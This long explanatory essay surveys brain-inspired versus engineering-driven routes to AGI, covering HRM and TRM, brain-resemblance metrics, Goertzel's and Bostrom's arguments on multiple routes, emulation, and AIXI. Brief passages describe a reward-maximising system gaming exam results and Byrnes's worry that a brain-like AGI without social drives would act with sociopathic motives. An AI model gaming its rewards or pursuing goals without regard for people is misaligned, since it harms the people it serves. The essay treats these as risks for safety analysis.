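The hierarchy, which HRM's developers had justified by reference to the brain, contributed little to the model's performance, while the refinement loop contributed a lot. Engineers had for years been building networks that repeat their own processing, though the loop could also be called brain-like, since people go back over their answers too.

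In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). She dropped the biological argument and replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network that improves a draft answer and a set of working notes in turn. She also removed a shortcut from the training. HRM's developers had adjusted the weights using only the last steps of each run, assuming the states had settled by then. TRM's training traces the error back through a complete cycle of updates. On very hard sudoku puzzles, restoring the shortcut lowered TRM's score from 87.4 to 56.5 per cent, while restoring two separate networks lowered it only to 82.4 per cent.

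| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 27 million | 7 million |
| ARC-AGI-1, reported by developers | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1, hidden puzzles | 32% | 40% |
| ARC-AGI-2, reported by developers | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, hidden puzzles | 2% | 6% |
| Hard sudoku | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Hard mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |

The sudoku score comes from a variant of TRM with about 5 million weights. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder collection of the same kind of puzzle as ARC-AGI-1. Much larger models have since overtaken both designs, including the version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that did badly on the interactive games. But the comparison between HRM and TRM is about which parts of a design produced its results, so neither has to be the best available.

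One failed ablation shows how little a biological rationale proves about the cause of a good score, though it can't show that hierarchies never help or that other ideas borrowed from the brain would do no better. The HRM paper had even reported a measured resemblance to the brain. Activity in the trained network spread over about 90 effective independent dimensions in the slow module and about 30 in the fast one. The paper compared this threefold difference with a ratio of about 2.25 on the same measure between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. The resemblance may be genuine, but a plain transformer without it did almost as well.

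### How researchers measure resemblance

The usual way to compare a network with a brain is to ask how well one predicts the other. Researchers show an animal or a person a set of pictures or sentences and record the responses. They give the same material to the network and note the activity of its units, $x_{i1}$ to $x_{in}$, for each item $i$. They then fit a weighted sum that predicts the response of one recorded site:

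$$\hat r_i = w_1x_{i1} + \dots + w_nx_{in} + b$$

They choose the weights using some of the items and test the predictions on the rest. Neurons don't respond identically each time, so even a perfect model couldn't predict a recording perfectly. To allow for that, researchers present the items repeatedly, split the repetitions into two halves and calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the average responses in each. The score is

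$$\text{score} = \frac{\operatorname{corr}(r, \hat r)}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

where $r$ is the average response in one half. If $\rho$ is 0.64, the best possible correlation is 0.8. A network whose predictions correlate at 0.48 scores 0.6, and accounts for 0.36 of the predictable variation.

A high score is weaker evidence of similarity than it may seem, because the fitting can ignore features that don't help predict the recordings. Suppose 50 of a network's 1,000 features match what the neurons respond to. The fitted sum can give the other 950 a weight of zero and predict the neurons' responses perfectly, even though most of the network's features match nothing in the recordings.

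Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Canada tested how well image-recognition networks predict the activity of neurons, and how well neurons predict the activity of the networks' units. Their study was published in March 2026 and is described in Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026). They recorded from 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, while two monkeys told objects apart in 1,320 pictures of things such as bears, chairs and aeroplanes. The networks predicted the neurons reasonably well, but the neurons were much worse at predicting the networks' units, many of which had no counterpart in the recordings.

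Muzellec and Kar could predict each monkey's recordings from the other's, so the method itself is unlikely to have produced the mismatch between the networks and the neurons. The recordings came from only a few hundred sites and could still have missed activity that would have matched some of the networks' other features. But Exame reports that the parts of the networks that best matched the neurons were better at predicting how the monkeys, and 80 human volunteers, performed on the same tasks. The unmatched parts may therefore be ways of recognising objects that primates don't use.

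### Whether better models are more brain-like

For some years, networks that were better at naming objects were also better at predicting activity in the visual cortex. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues reported this in 2014, and it encouraged the hope that engineers who only wanted accuracy would end up building networks that work like the brain. In vision that trend has weakened. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks of different designs and sizes and reported in 2025 that larger ones kept getting closer to human behaviour, while their match with neural recordings levelled off. Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre argued the same year that the most accurate recent networks predict monkey neurons worse than some older ones do. Muzellec and Kar found that greater network capacity made neurons easier to predict from networks but made networks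 harder to predict from neurons.

Meta researchers got a more encouraging result in 2025 when they trained versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled pictures, and compared them with scans of people's brains. Models resembled the brain more when they were larger, trained for longer, or trained on pictures of everyday human surroundings rather than satellite or microscope images. These results need not conflict with the others. A scan averages over many neurons, while an electrode in a monkey picks up only a few, so a network could match the coarse pattern without matching individual cells. The Meta team also tested prediction in only one direction.

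The pattern in language is similar. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues reported that models which were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, and that the best of them accounted for nearly all the predictable variation in some data. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues tested models of eight sizes at 34 stages of training. The match with the brain's language areas rose early, while the models were learning grammar, then levelled off as they continued to gain knowledge and reasoning ability. Once a model was better than people at predicting the next word, further improvement at that task no longer improved the match.

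Some of the earlier scores were also too high. Brain activity changes slowly, so two scans taken a few seconds apart look alike whatever the person is hearing. If researchers assign scans to the fitting set and the test set at random, many test scans have close neighbours in the fitting set. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues found that, with random assignment, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted one well-known set of recordings better than a language model did. Keeping each passage's scans in the same set avoids the problem. Language models still predict brain activity on this stricter test, though less well.

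### What resemblance would prove

An AI system could strongly resemble the brain without its engineers having borrowed anything from neuroscience. Language models can be used to predict activity in the brain's language areas, but their developers were trying to predict text. A more likely explanation for the resemblance is that two systems that process the same sentences come to represent some of the same information, such as which words are nouns.

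Like Hassabis and colleagues, Gershman thinks that engineers, at least those who want human-like intelligence, can take encouragement when neuroscientists find signs of an existing algorithm in the brain. He calls this convergence and gives randomness as an example. Neurons respond unpredictably, perhaps for some of the same reasons that engineers use random numbers, such as to explore new options or represent uncertainty. He considers convergence neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm, and warns against reducing the brain to a single number for engineers to maximise. The history of attention and transformers suggests that engineers who insisted on convergence would have rejected some very successful designs.

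Neuroscientists disagree about how much a model that predicts brain activity explains about the brain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes a new group of models that teams at Meta, Stanford and Neuralink, among others, have released or begun to build. The teams train large networks on many brain recordings and expect more data to keep improving them, as it did with LLMs. Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault have debated in print whether such models will help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation must include the body. A network that correctly predicted the activity of every neuron could be nearly as hard to understand as the brain, although experimenters could freely inspect and alter its parts.

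Engineers learn more from changing a network than from comparing it with a brain. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues replaced the first layer of several vision networks with a fixed simulation of the primary visual cortex, including the randomness in how its cells respond. The modified networks were considerably harder to fool with subtly manipulated images, but a few percentage points less accurate on ordinary ones.

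## The argument that many routes could work

Goertzel's list of aircraft implies that brain-inspired and engineering-driven developers could both succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar-sounding claim in *Superintelligence* (2014), but it needs different evidence.

Goertzel thinks at least two quite different designs would each produce AGI if somebody built them. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, Bostrom argues that having several possible paths makes it more likely that people will get there somehow.

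Either claim can be true without the other. If only one of three keys opens a door, trying all three still improves the odds of opening it. Ten designs for AGI, on the other hand, might all be workable in principle but cost more than anyone can pay. Goertzel would then be right that many designs could work, but the odds of anyone building an AGI would still be poor.

The two men also have different goals in mind. Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. His paths include improving human brains biologically, connecting them to computers, and organising people better, none of which is a design for AGI. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation the same year, he wrote that several paths should eventually lead to superintelligence, but that nobody knows which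 will get there first.

### Goertzel's four families

Goertzel's 2014 survey classifies AGI designs as symbolic, emergentist, hybrid or universalist. Goertzel took the first three names from a 2008 survey by Wlodek Duch, as he acknowledges in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), and added the fourth himself.

| Family | Where intelligence is supposed to come from | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
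| Symbolic | Explicit facts and rules | Cyc | Learning and creativity |
| Emergentist | The interaction of many simple units | Stephen Grossberg's networks, modelled on particular brain regions | Abstract reasoning and language, until recently |
| Hybrid | Both of these, sharing the work | CogPrime, the design behind OpenCog | Getting the parts to help one another |
| Universalist | A perfect predictor with unlimited computing power, cut down to a practical size | AIXI | Cutting it down |

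*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) repeated Goertzel's 2014 judgement that emergentist systems alone had not managed abstract reasoning or complex language. That judgement dated quickly, because OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022. ChatGPT is built on a large language model, which is emergentist because its abilities arise from training rather than from hand-written rules. One of the main reasons for preferring a hybrid design is therefore much weaker now.

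Hybrids are also hard to build. Pennachin and Goertzel warned in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) that engineers can't simply combine modules from different traditions, because the modules need a common way of representing knowledge and most of the borrowed ideas have to be reinvented to fit it. CogPrime also depends on what Goertzel calls cognitive synergy. When one process gets stuck because its options multiply too fast, another has to solve the problem. Goertzel and Monroe add in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2017) that ten processes may work well together even though no five of them do. Engineers who built half of such a system would therefore learn little about whether the whole would work.

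Pennachin and Goertzel thought that many of the contributors to their book had to be significantly wrong, since their approaches contradicted one another. Even so, most of the routes need not fail, because two designers with incompatible theories of intelligence can both build machines that work. The Montgolfiers, for example, were wrong about the gas in their balloon, but it still flew.

Goertzel has a theoretical reason for expecting several designs to succeed. He holds that a system with limited resources can be generally intelligent in a complex environment only if its inner workings mirror the main patterns of that environment. On this view, the brain has hierarchies because the world is full of them. Goertzel and Monroe conclude that many approaches to AGI are workable and that all of them are likely to develop some similar structures. They admit that a detailed theory is "not yet at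 hand", so this is a conjecture. If it is right, the routes are more like the aeroplane and the helicopter, which both use wings in moving air, than like the blimp and the rocket. It would also mean that a developer who couldn't produce the necessary structures would fail on every route, which would make Bostrom's odds worse.

### What extra routes add to the odds

Suppose that three routes each have a 30 per cent chance of reaching AGI, and that success or failure on one tells us nothing about the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

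$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$$

Now suppose there is an obstacle that would block all three routes, with a 50 per cent chance that it exists. If it doesn't, each route has a 60 per cent chance. Each route still has a 30 per cent chance overall, because half of 60 is 30. But the chance that at least one succeeds falls to

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.4^3) \approx 47\%$$

All these numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases grows as people add routes.

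| Number of routes | Independent | With a possible shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

If the routes may share an obstacle, the chance that at least one route succeeds can never exceed 50 per cent, however many laboratories join in. After two routes fail, the third would still have a 30 per cent chance if the routes were independent, but if they may share an obstacle, the two failures are evidence that it exists, and the third route's chance falls to about 8 per cent.

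In the case of the three keys, by contrast, at most one route can work. If each has a 30 per cent chance of being that one, the chances add up, and there is a 90 per cent chance that one of them works. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest when Goertzel's claim is false.

The shared obstacle could be a missing idea, such as how a system can keep learning after training without damaging what it already knows. LLMs, world models and most reinforcement learning systems are neural networks trained by small adjustments to their weights, so this problem could stop any of them. Researchers may also be unable to tell a partial success from a dead end, like the researcher with the trebuchet. General intelligence might need more computation than anyone can afford. The obstacle could also be unrelated to intelligence, since nearly all the routes depend on advanced chips from a handful of factories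 and on investors who could lose confidence in all of them at once.

A second route adds little to the chance of success if both depend on solving the same problem. In early flight, the lack of a light, powerful engine held back both the aeroplane and the helicopter. The balloon needed no engine, and it flew in 1783. In AI, the closest equivalent to the balloon is whole brain emulation. Bostrom thought that it would need very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory, so it might succeed even if nobody worked out what intelligence is.

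### Blimps and rockets do different jobs

Probability aside, one weakness of Goertzel's comparison is that "flying" is such a broad goal that many methods achieve it. Blimps, aeroplanes and rockets all leave the ground, but fewer methods work for a more specific task. A rocket can't hover over a stadium for an afternoon as a blimp can, only rockets have put people into orbit, and only aeroplanes carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic in a day.

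Different routes to AGI may likewise lead to different kinds of machine. Suppose one laboratory builds a system that can prove theorems but not clear a table, and another builds a robot with the opposite abilities. Neither system is an AGI, so together they would be good evidence that many routes lead to useful AI, but no evidence that many routes lead to AGI.

An engineer might answer that the two systems can be combined. Aircraft designers did this with the tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter, then swings its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. It is heavier and more complicated than a plain aeroplane, and it took decades to develop. Combining systems is easier in AI, because one program can call another with almost no overhead, and an LLM can already give instructions to a robot. Whether such a combination would be general is unclear, because many jobs need each part to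 interpret information from the others. A nurse moving a patient, for example, combines what she sees, what her hands feel and what the patient has just told her.

### Routes that investment closes

A route can also be abandoned because nobody funds it. In 1936 the airship Hindenburg carried paying passengers between Germany and the United States in two or three days, which no airline could yet do by aeroplane. After it burned in 1937, investors put their money into aeroplanes, which were improving fast. Nobody knows how good airships would be today if they had received the same investment over the past 90 years.

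AI researchers may have made similar choices by accident. In 2020 Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea can win because it suits the available chips, not because it is better. Chips designed for video games turned out to be excellent at the arithmetic of neural networks, but they are much less useful for programs that follow long chains of logical rules or for networks whose units send occasional pulses. Once companies had made money from neural networks, chip makers designed new chips to run these networks, which increased the advantage.

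This affects Bostrom's odds but not Goertzel's claim, since a neglected design would still work if somebody built it. In the example with three independent routes, investors might move their money to a favourite, cutting the chances of the other two from 30 per cent to 10 per cent each. The favourite's chance would then have to rise from 30 to about 58 per cent to keep the overall chance of success at 66 per cent.

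Researchers sometimes return to abandoned routes, though. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, recounts that rule-based programs had prevailed over neural networks by 1971. Neural networks came back decades later. The success of LLMs has also made investors willing to fund other methods they would once have ignored.

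### What experts have said

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts about human-level machine intelligence, which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They reported the answers in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. One question was which research approaches "might contribute the most" to developing such a machine. Respondents chose from a list and could tick as many items as they liked. The results page of PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, gives these figures:

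| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine many cognitive functions | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large collections of data | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
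| Programs that evolve by selection | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

Only 170 of the 549 people invited took part. The response rate ranged from 65 per cent among people who had attended AGI conferences to 10 per cent among members of the Greek AI society. Müller and Bostrom found that the groups gave similar answers except on whole brain emulation, which 46 per cent of the AGI group chose, compared with none of the 29 people who replied from the 100 most cited AI researchers. But even if one in ten such researchers believed in emulation, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none of the 29 chose it.

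The average respondent ticked between four and five approaches, but the question asked what might *contribute*, so the answers don't show whether respondents thought many routes could work. Someone who ticked both neural networks and cognitive science may have thought that either would be enough, or that AGI would need both as parts of a single route. LLMs later came from neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, each of which fewer than four in ten respondents chose.

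The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes a recent report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI researchers. In that report, 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. This figure does not fully support the article's headline, because a researcher could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect an LLM with one or two additions to succeed.

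AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67 per cent worked mainly in universities, 19 per cent worked in corporate research, and about 20 per cent were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and a little over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76 per cent figure may also be based on fewer than 475 people. People who run large training programmes were probably a small part of the sample. They know the most about what scaling can do, but they also have the most to gain from believing in it.

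In the same survey, about 62 per cent of respondents said that at least half of a system would have to consist of symbolic techniques for it to reason as well as a person. What they meant by half is hard to know, because nobody has a unit for measuring such a share. For example, when an LLM uses a symbolic technique by calling a calculator, the calculator might be a tiny part of the code but determine the whole answer.

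AAAI published these results in March 2025, before any model had learned ARC Prize's puzzle games faster than people. Respondents might be less sceptical today, or say that the newest systems involve much more than scaling. The jobs experts have taken provide newer evidence of what they believe.

### The routes investors are paying for

Flapping Airplanes is one of several laboratories founded to look for something better than today's LLMs. LeCun left Meta in 2025 and started AMI Labs to build the predictive systems he favours, which are known as world models. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), differs from an LLM in what it predicts. A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including the movement of each leaf on a tree. JEPA first compresses a scene $x$ into a short summary $s(x)$. Given an action $a$, it then tries to predict the summary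 of the next scene $y$, and training reduces the error

$$E = \lVert P(s(x), a) - s(y) \rVert$$

where $P$ is the part that predicts. The leaves can drop out, because nothing requires the summary to include them. There is an obvious way to cheat, which is to give every scene the same summary and so make the error zero. Much of the work on such systems goes into preventing that.

In 2025, before LeCun left, Meta demonstrated such a model, V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. To move a cup, the robot starts with a picture of the desired result. It tries out many possible movements in the model, picks the one whose predicted summary is closest to the summary of that picture, makes the first part of the movement and then plans again. According to Transformer, it could move objects it had never seen before. This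 is impressive, but the tasks were short, and moving a cup is a long way from planning abstract work such as entering a new market, which AMI Labs hopes to achieve.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to work mainly on reinforcement learning. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence each raised more than $1 billion in the first half of 2026. Silver's best evidence is AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. But Go has a definite winner and a computer can play millions of games in a day, while running a school has no such clear result and can't be practised that quickly. In 2025 Silver and Sutton suggested basing rewards on things people can measure, such as exam results or a patient's heart rate. However, a system that maximises exam results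 may find ways to do so that teach nobody anything.

Learning from experience can also take an enormous amount of practice. Transformer compares a teenager in Florida, who needs 50 hours of supervised driving, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager drives about 1,500 miles, so the cars have had over 130,000 times as much practice on real roads alone. The comparison is a little unfair, since the teenager has already spent 16 years learning to see and move. A good world model might reduce the practice needed by letting a system rehearse an action before trying it. Transformer therefore treats world models and reinforcement learning as separate bets, where progress on one would help the other.

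Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with exact rules, as Marcus recommends. According to AAAI, they are attractive because formal reasoning guarantees a correct conclusion from correct premises, whereas an LLM's reasoning is only plausible. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, for example, proves theorems by first using rules to deduce everything it can from the diagram. If that isn't enough, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the deduction starts again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The company Harmonic, which raised $120 million in November 2025, divides the work the same way in other areas of mathematics, with software that checks every step of a proof.

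A checker works only on what somebody can state exactly. It can confirm that a proof follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real bridge or a real patient. The method is therefore best suited to mathematics and software. It may be much less useful for judging whether a colleague is upset.

None of these routes is fully separate from LLMs. The companies that sell LLMs already train them with reinforcement learning and let them run exact programs, and Transformer reports that Google DeepMind is building world models too. The large companies can also adopt anything useful that the new laboratories find. This makes good ideas more likely to be used, but it also means that the three funded routes are far from independent chances of success. Transformer also points out that LLMs may reach AGI, "whatever it means", before any of the alternatives are ready.

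### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation has attracted much less money, although biologists have done much of the preliminary work for other purposes. It needs three technologies. The first is a way to scan a preserved brain in great detail, usually by cutting it into thin slices and imaging them with electron microscopes. The second is software that turns the images into a map of neurons and their connections, and then into a working model. The third is a computer that can run the model.

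Mapping has advanced furthest. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with nearly 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly 1/500 of the volume of the whole brain. The map contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The project had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of the neurons while the mouse watched videos.

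A human brain is far larger again. A team from Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at the same resolution it would need

$$1.4 \times 10^{15} \times 1.2 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bytes}$$

or about 1.7 zettabytes, which is over a million times as much.

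Emulating a brain takes more than a map of its wiring. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986, but nobody has built a model that reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which cells connect but leaves out much of how strongly they affect one another and how chemical signals alter them. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that an emulation would have to include individual molecules and is therefore infeasible.

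Fly simulations suggest that less detail may be enough for some purposes. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fly's brain from its wiring map and the likely effect of each cell on its neighbours, giving every neuron the same simple properties. When they switched on the cells that taste sugar, the model activated the cells that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this kind of model to a simulated fly's body, which walked, groomed and fed. But separate software turned a few of the brain model's signals into leg movements, so the wiring didn't produce the walking by itself. Neither model learns from experience or reproduces the habits of the particular fly that was mapped, and a full emulation would have to do both.

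### Whether the order of arrival matters

Bostrom's argument about odds counts reaching artificial general intelligence by any route as a success. If some routes are more dangerous than others, adding a route can make the outcome worse, because a more dangerous route may then succeed first.

In a 2014 article, Bostrom ranked the routes by how well builders would understand the result. He preferred a mathematical route, in which programmers work everything out from first principles and can prove theorems about how the system will behave. He was wary of "neuromorphic AI", a term he used for any design that borrows elements from the brain, not only for chips that imitate nerve cells. Its builders might copy enough of the brain to make the system work without knowing why it worked.

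Bostrom disliked both brain-inspired design and brute computational force because either could let developers succeed without understanding what they had built. Both brain-inspired and engineering-driven work can now succeed in this way, which limits how far his argument applies to present choices. LLMs are engineering-driven, but nobody derived them from first principles, and their makers can't prove theorems about how they will behave. A developer who gave up brain-inspired design for LLMs would therefore not have moved to the route Bostrom recommended.

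Emulation might seem safer because a copied person would be a familiar kind of mind. *Superintelligence 27*, a later discussion from the same reading group, covers Bostrom's assessment of this argument in the book. People would know much less about how a modified copy would behave. Emulations might inherit human values, but a crude copy could be good enough to do a job without inheriting them, and many people are not very nice. The transition to superintelligence might also be slower, which would give people time to react but could leave several powerful groups competing. If somebody then built a different kind of AI, the world would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Bostrom thought that emulation would probably make the first transition less risky, but was unsure about the total risk.

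He also thought that research on emulation would probably produce neuromorphic AI first. Anyone who learns enough to copy a whole brain will first learn some of its methods, which can be used without copying the rest. If so, funding emulation because it is safe could speed up a route that he considered unsafe.

Byrnes agrees that brain-like AGI would come before emulation, because he thinks understanding the brain's main learning method is easier than copying every detail. He is more concerned that neuroscientists might work out how the cortex learns before they understand the innate drives behind compassion and friendship. Somebody could then build a very capable machine that lacks those drives and, by default, has the motives of a sociopath. He would therefore like neuroscientists to study the social drives first.

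In *Foom & Doom*, two essays from June 2025, Byrnes argued that such a machine would also be harder to make safe than an LLM. An LLM picks up many ordinary human habits by imitating human writing, but a brain-like machine would choose whatever actions its rewards favoured. He expects it to arrive suddenly, perhaps from a small group with modest hardware, leaving little time to study weaker versions.

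His forecast depends on the cortex having one fairly simple learning method that a small group could discover, which many neuroscientists doubt. The contrast with LLMs may also be shrinking, since companies now use much more than imitation and add a great deal of reinforcement learning. And it may be impossible to study the drives without helping people build the machine. If Marblestone is right that AI lacks the brain's inborn loss functions, publishing an account of them would help someone who wanted a capable machine and didn't care whether it was kind.

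## What a theory of general intelligence would have to supply

Bostrom's preferred route, in which programmers work out an AI from first principles, needs a theory that nobody has yet. Aerodynamics gives some idea of what such a theory would have to do. It gives engineers quantities worth measuring, equations that predict a design's performance before anyone builds it, and limits that no design can exceed.

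The lift coefficient is one of those quantities, and it let the Wrights compare wings of different sizes. Another is the Reynolds number, which is the wing's length from front to back times the speed and density of the air, divided by the air's viscosity. At moderate speeds, air flows the same way around a small model and a full-sized wing of the same shape if their Reynolds numbers match, so engineers know when to trust a test on a model.

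A limit can save an inventor years of work. A hovering rotor has to push air downwards, and the least power this takes follows from the propeller theory that Rankine and Froude worked out for ships:

$$P = \sqrt{\frac{T^3}{2\rho A}}$$

Here $T$ is the thrust, $\rho$ the density of the air and $A$ the area that the rotor sweeps. A craft and pilot weighing 100 kilograms need a thrust of 981 newtons. With an open rotor one metre in radius, hovering takes at least

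$$\sqrt{\frac{981^3}{2 \times 1.225 \times 3.14}} \approx 11{,}000 \text{ watts}$$

A fit cyclist can produce about 1,000 watts for a short time, so no improvement to the blades will let a person hover by pedalling a rotor that small. A rotor ten times as wide needs a tenth of the power. The Canadian team that won a prize for a pedal-powered helicopter in 2013 used four rotors, each about 20 metres across.

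### Feathers, bats and gas in a bottle

Marr (1982) asked for a theory of this kind in *Vision*, where he compared studying neurons with studying feathers. He also gave the example of gas in a bottle. Physicists describe the gas by its temperature, pressure and density, without writing an equation for every particle, and then show that this description agrees in principle with one at the level of particles. Marr wanted a similar account of what the brain computes and why.

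A few conditions that a fair bill must meet are enough to determine that a cash register should add prices. Nobody has found a comparable set of conditions for general intelligence, which is a large part of the difficulty.

LeCun has asked what the equivalent of aerodynamics is for intelligence. In lectures in the 2010s he showed the Avion III, a bat-winged machine that the French engineer Clément Ader built in the 1890s and that never made a sustained flight. LeCun was happy to take ideas from nature, but he thought engineers also need a way to tell which details matter and which are accidents of evolution or biochemistry.

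Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson argue in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* that AI and cognitive science have both given up looking for a general theory of intelligence. AI researchers retreated to computer science and solved particular problems, while cognitive scientists concentrated on human beings. They think the field needs a theory that treats people and computers as special cases, describing how people think and prescribing how computers should. Aerodynamics does both for flight, as it explains how a gull stays up and helps engineers design a glider.

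### A perfect agent that nobody can build

The most complete mathematical theory of general intelligence starts with the problem of predicting what comes next. Most people expect the series 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, and then gives 58. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Marcus Hutter use this example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They say that people choose 10 because they follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

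In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned that rule into a method of prediction. His method considers every computer program that would print the series so far and gives each one a weight of $2^{-l}$, where $l$ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. It then combines the programs' predictions according to these weights. If the rule "add two" took 20 bits and the longer formula took 50, the first would have $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times the weight of the second.

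Solomonoff also proved that if some program of $K$ bits describes the source of the data, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to no more than about $0.35K$, however long the series runs. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 35.

Hutter extended the method from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, treats each program as a possible world that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. At each step it keeps the programs that fit the history so far, weights them by length, considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter defined a reduced version that considers only programs up to a chosen length and running time. According to the project's own summary, which Wang quotes, this version is still more intelligent than any other program within the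 same limits. But its computing time per move doubles with each extra bit of permitted length. A limit of 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text, allows about $10^{301}$ programs.

### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they express it as a single number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

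- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which sets the chances of each observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V(\pi, \mu)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight.
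- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of all these weighted rewards.

Two games adapted from *Universal Intelligence* show how the sum works. In the switching game, after a free opening move, a player earns $2^{-k}$ in round $k$ for making a different move from the last one. A player who switches every time earns $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 1$. In the other game, which has a playground slide, resting at the bottom in round $k$ earns $2^{-k}/16$. Climbing earns nothing, but in the next round the player slides down and earns the full $2^{-k}$ for that round. A player who always rests earns $\tfrac1{16}$ in total, and one who always climbs earns $\tfrac13$.

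Suppose that the switching game takes 10 bits to describe and the slide takes 14. Both numbers are invented. One agent switches but always rests, and another never switches but always climbs. Their scores from these two games are

$$2^{-10} \times 1 + 2^{-14} \times \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 0.00098$$

$$2^{-10} \times 0 + 2^{-14} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.00002$$

The agent that does well in the simpler game scores about 48 times as much, although it never plans ahead. The full measure adds every other environment in the same way.

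Some of the resulting rankings are sensible. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, and it ranks below an agent that just keeps a table of which actions have worked well. But Legg and Hutter thought that human brains might be so specialised for human senses that they would not score much higher than some learning algorithms. A machine could therefore get a high score without being an AGI as most people understand the term.

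Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$, because it depends on $K$, which is itself uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one that does a job would require knowing what all the shorter ones do. Some of those run forever, and Turing's 1936 work implies that no general method can tell which. Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one without any pattern, and check for as many patterns as they can. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness estimated the measure by running agents on a large sample of randomly generated environments.

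The choice of programming language is harder to defend. Program lengths differ between languages, though Legg and Hutter point out that the difference can't exceed a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable languages. But if another language needed 14 bits for the switching game and 10 for the slide, the climber would score 0.00033 and the switcher 0.00012, so a change of four bits would reverse their order. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a bad enough choice of language can stop even AIXI from exploring.

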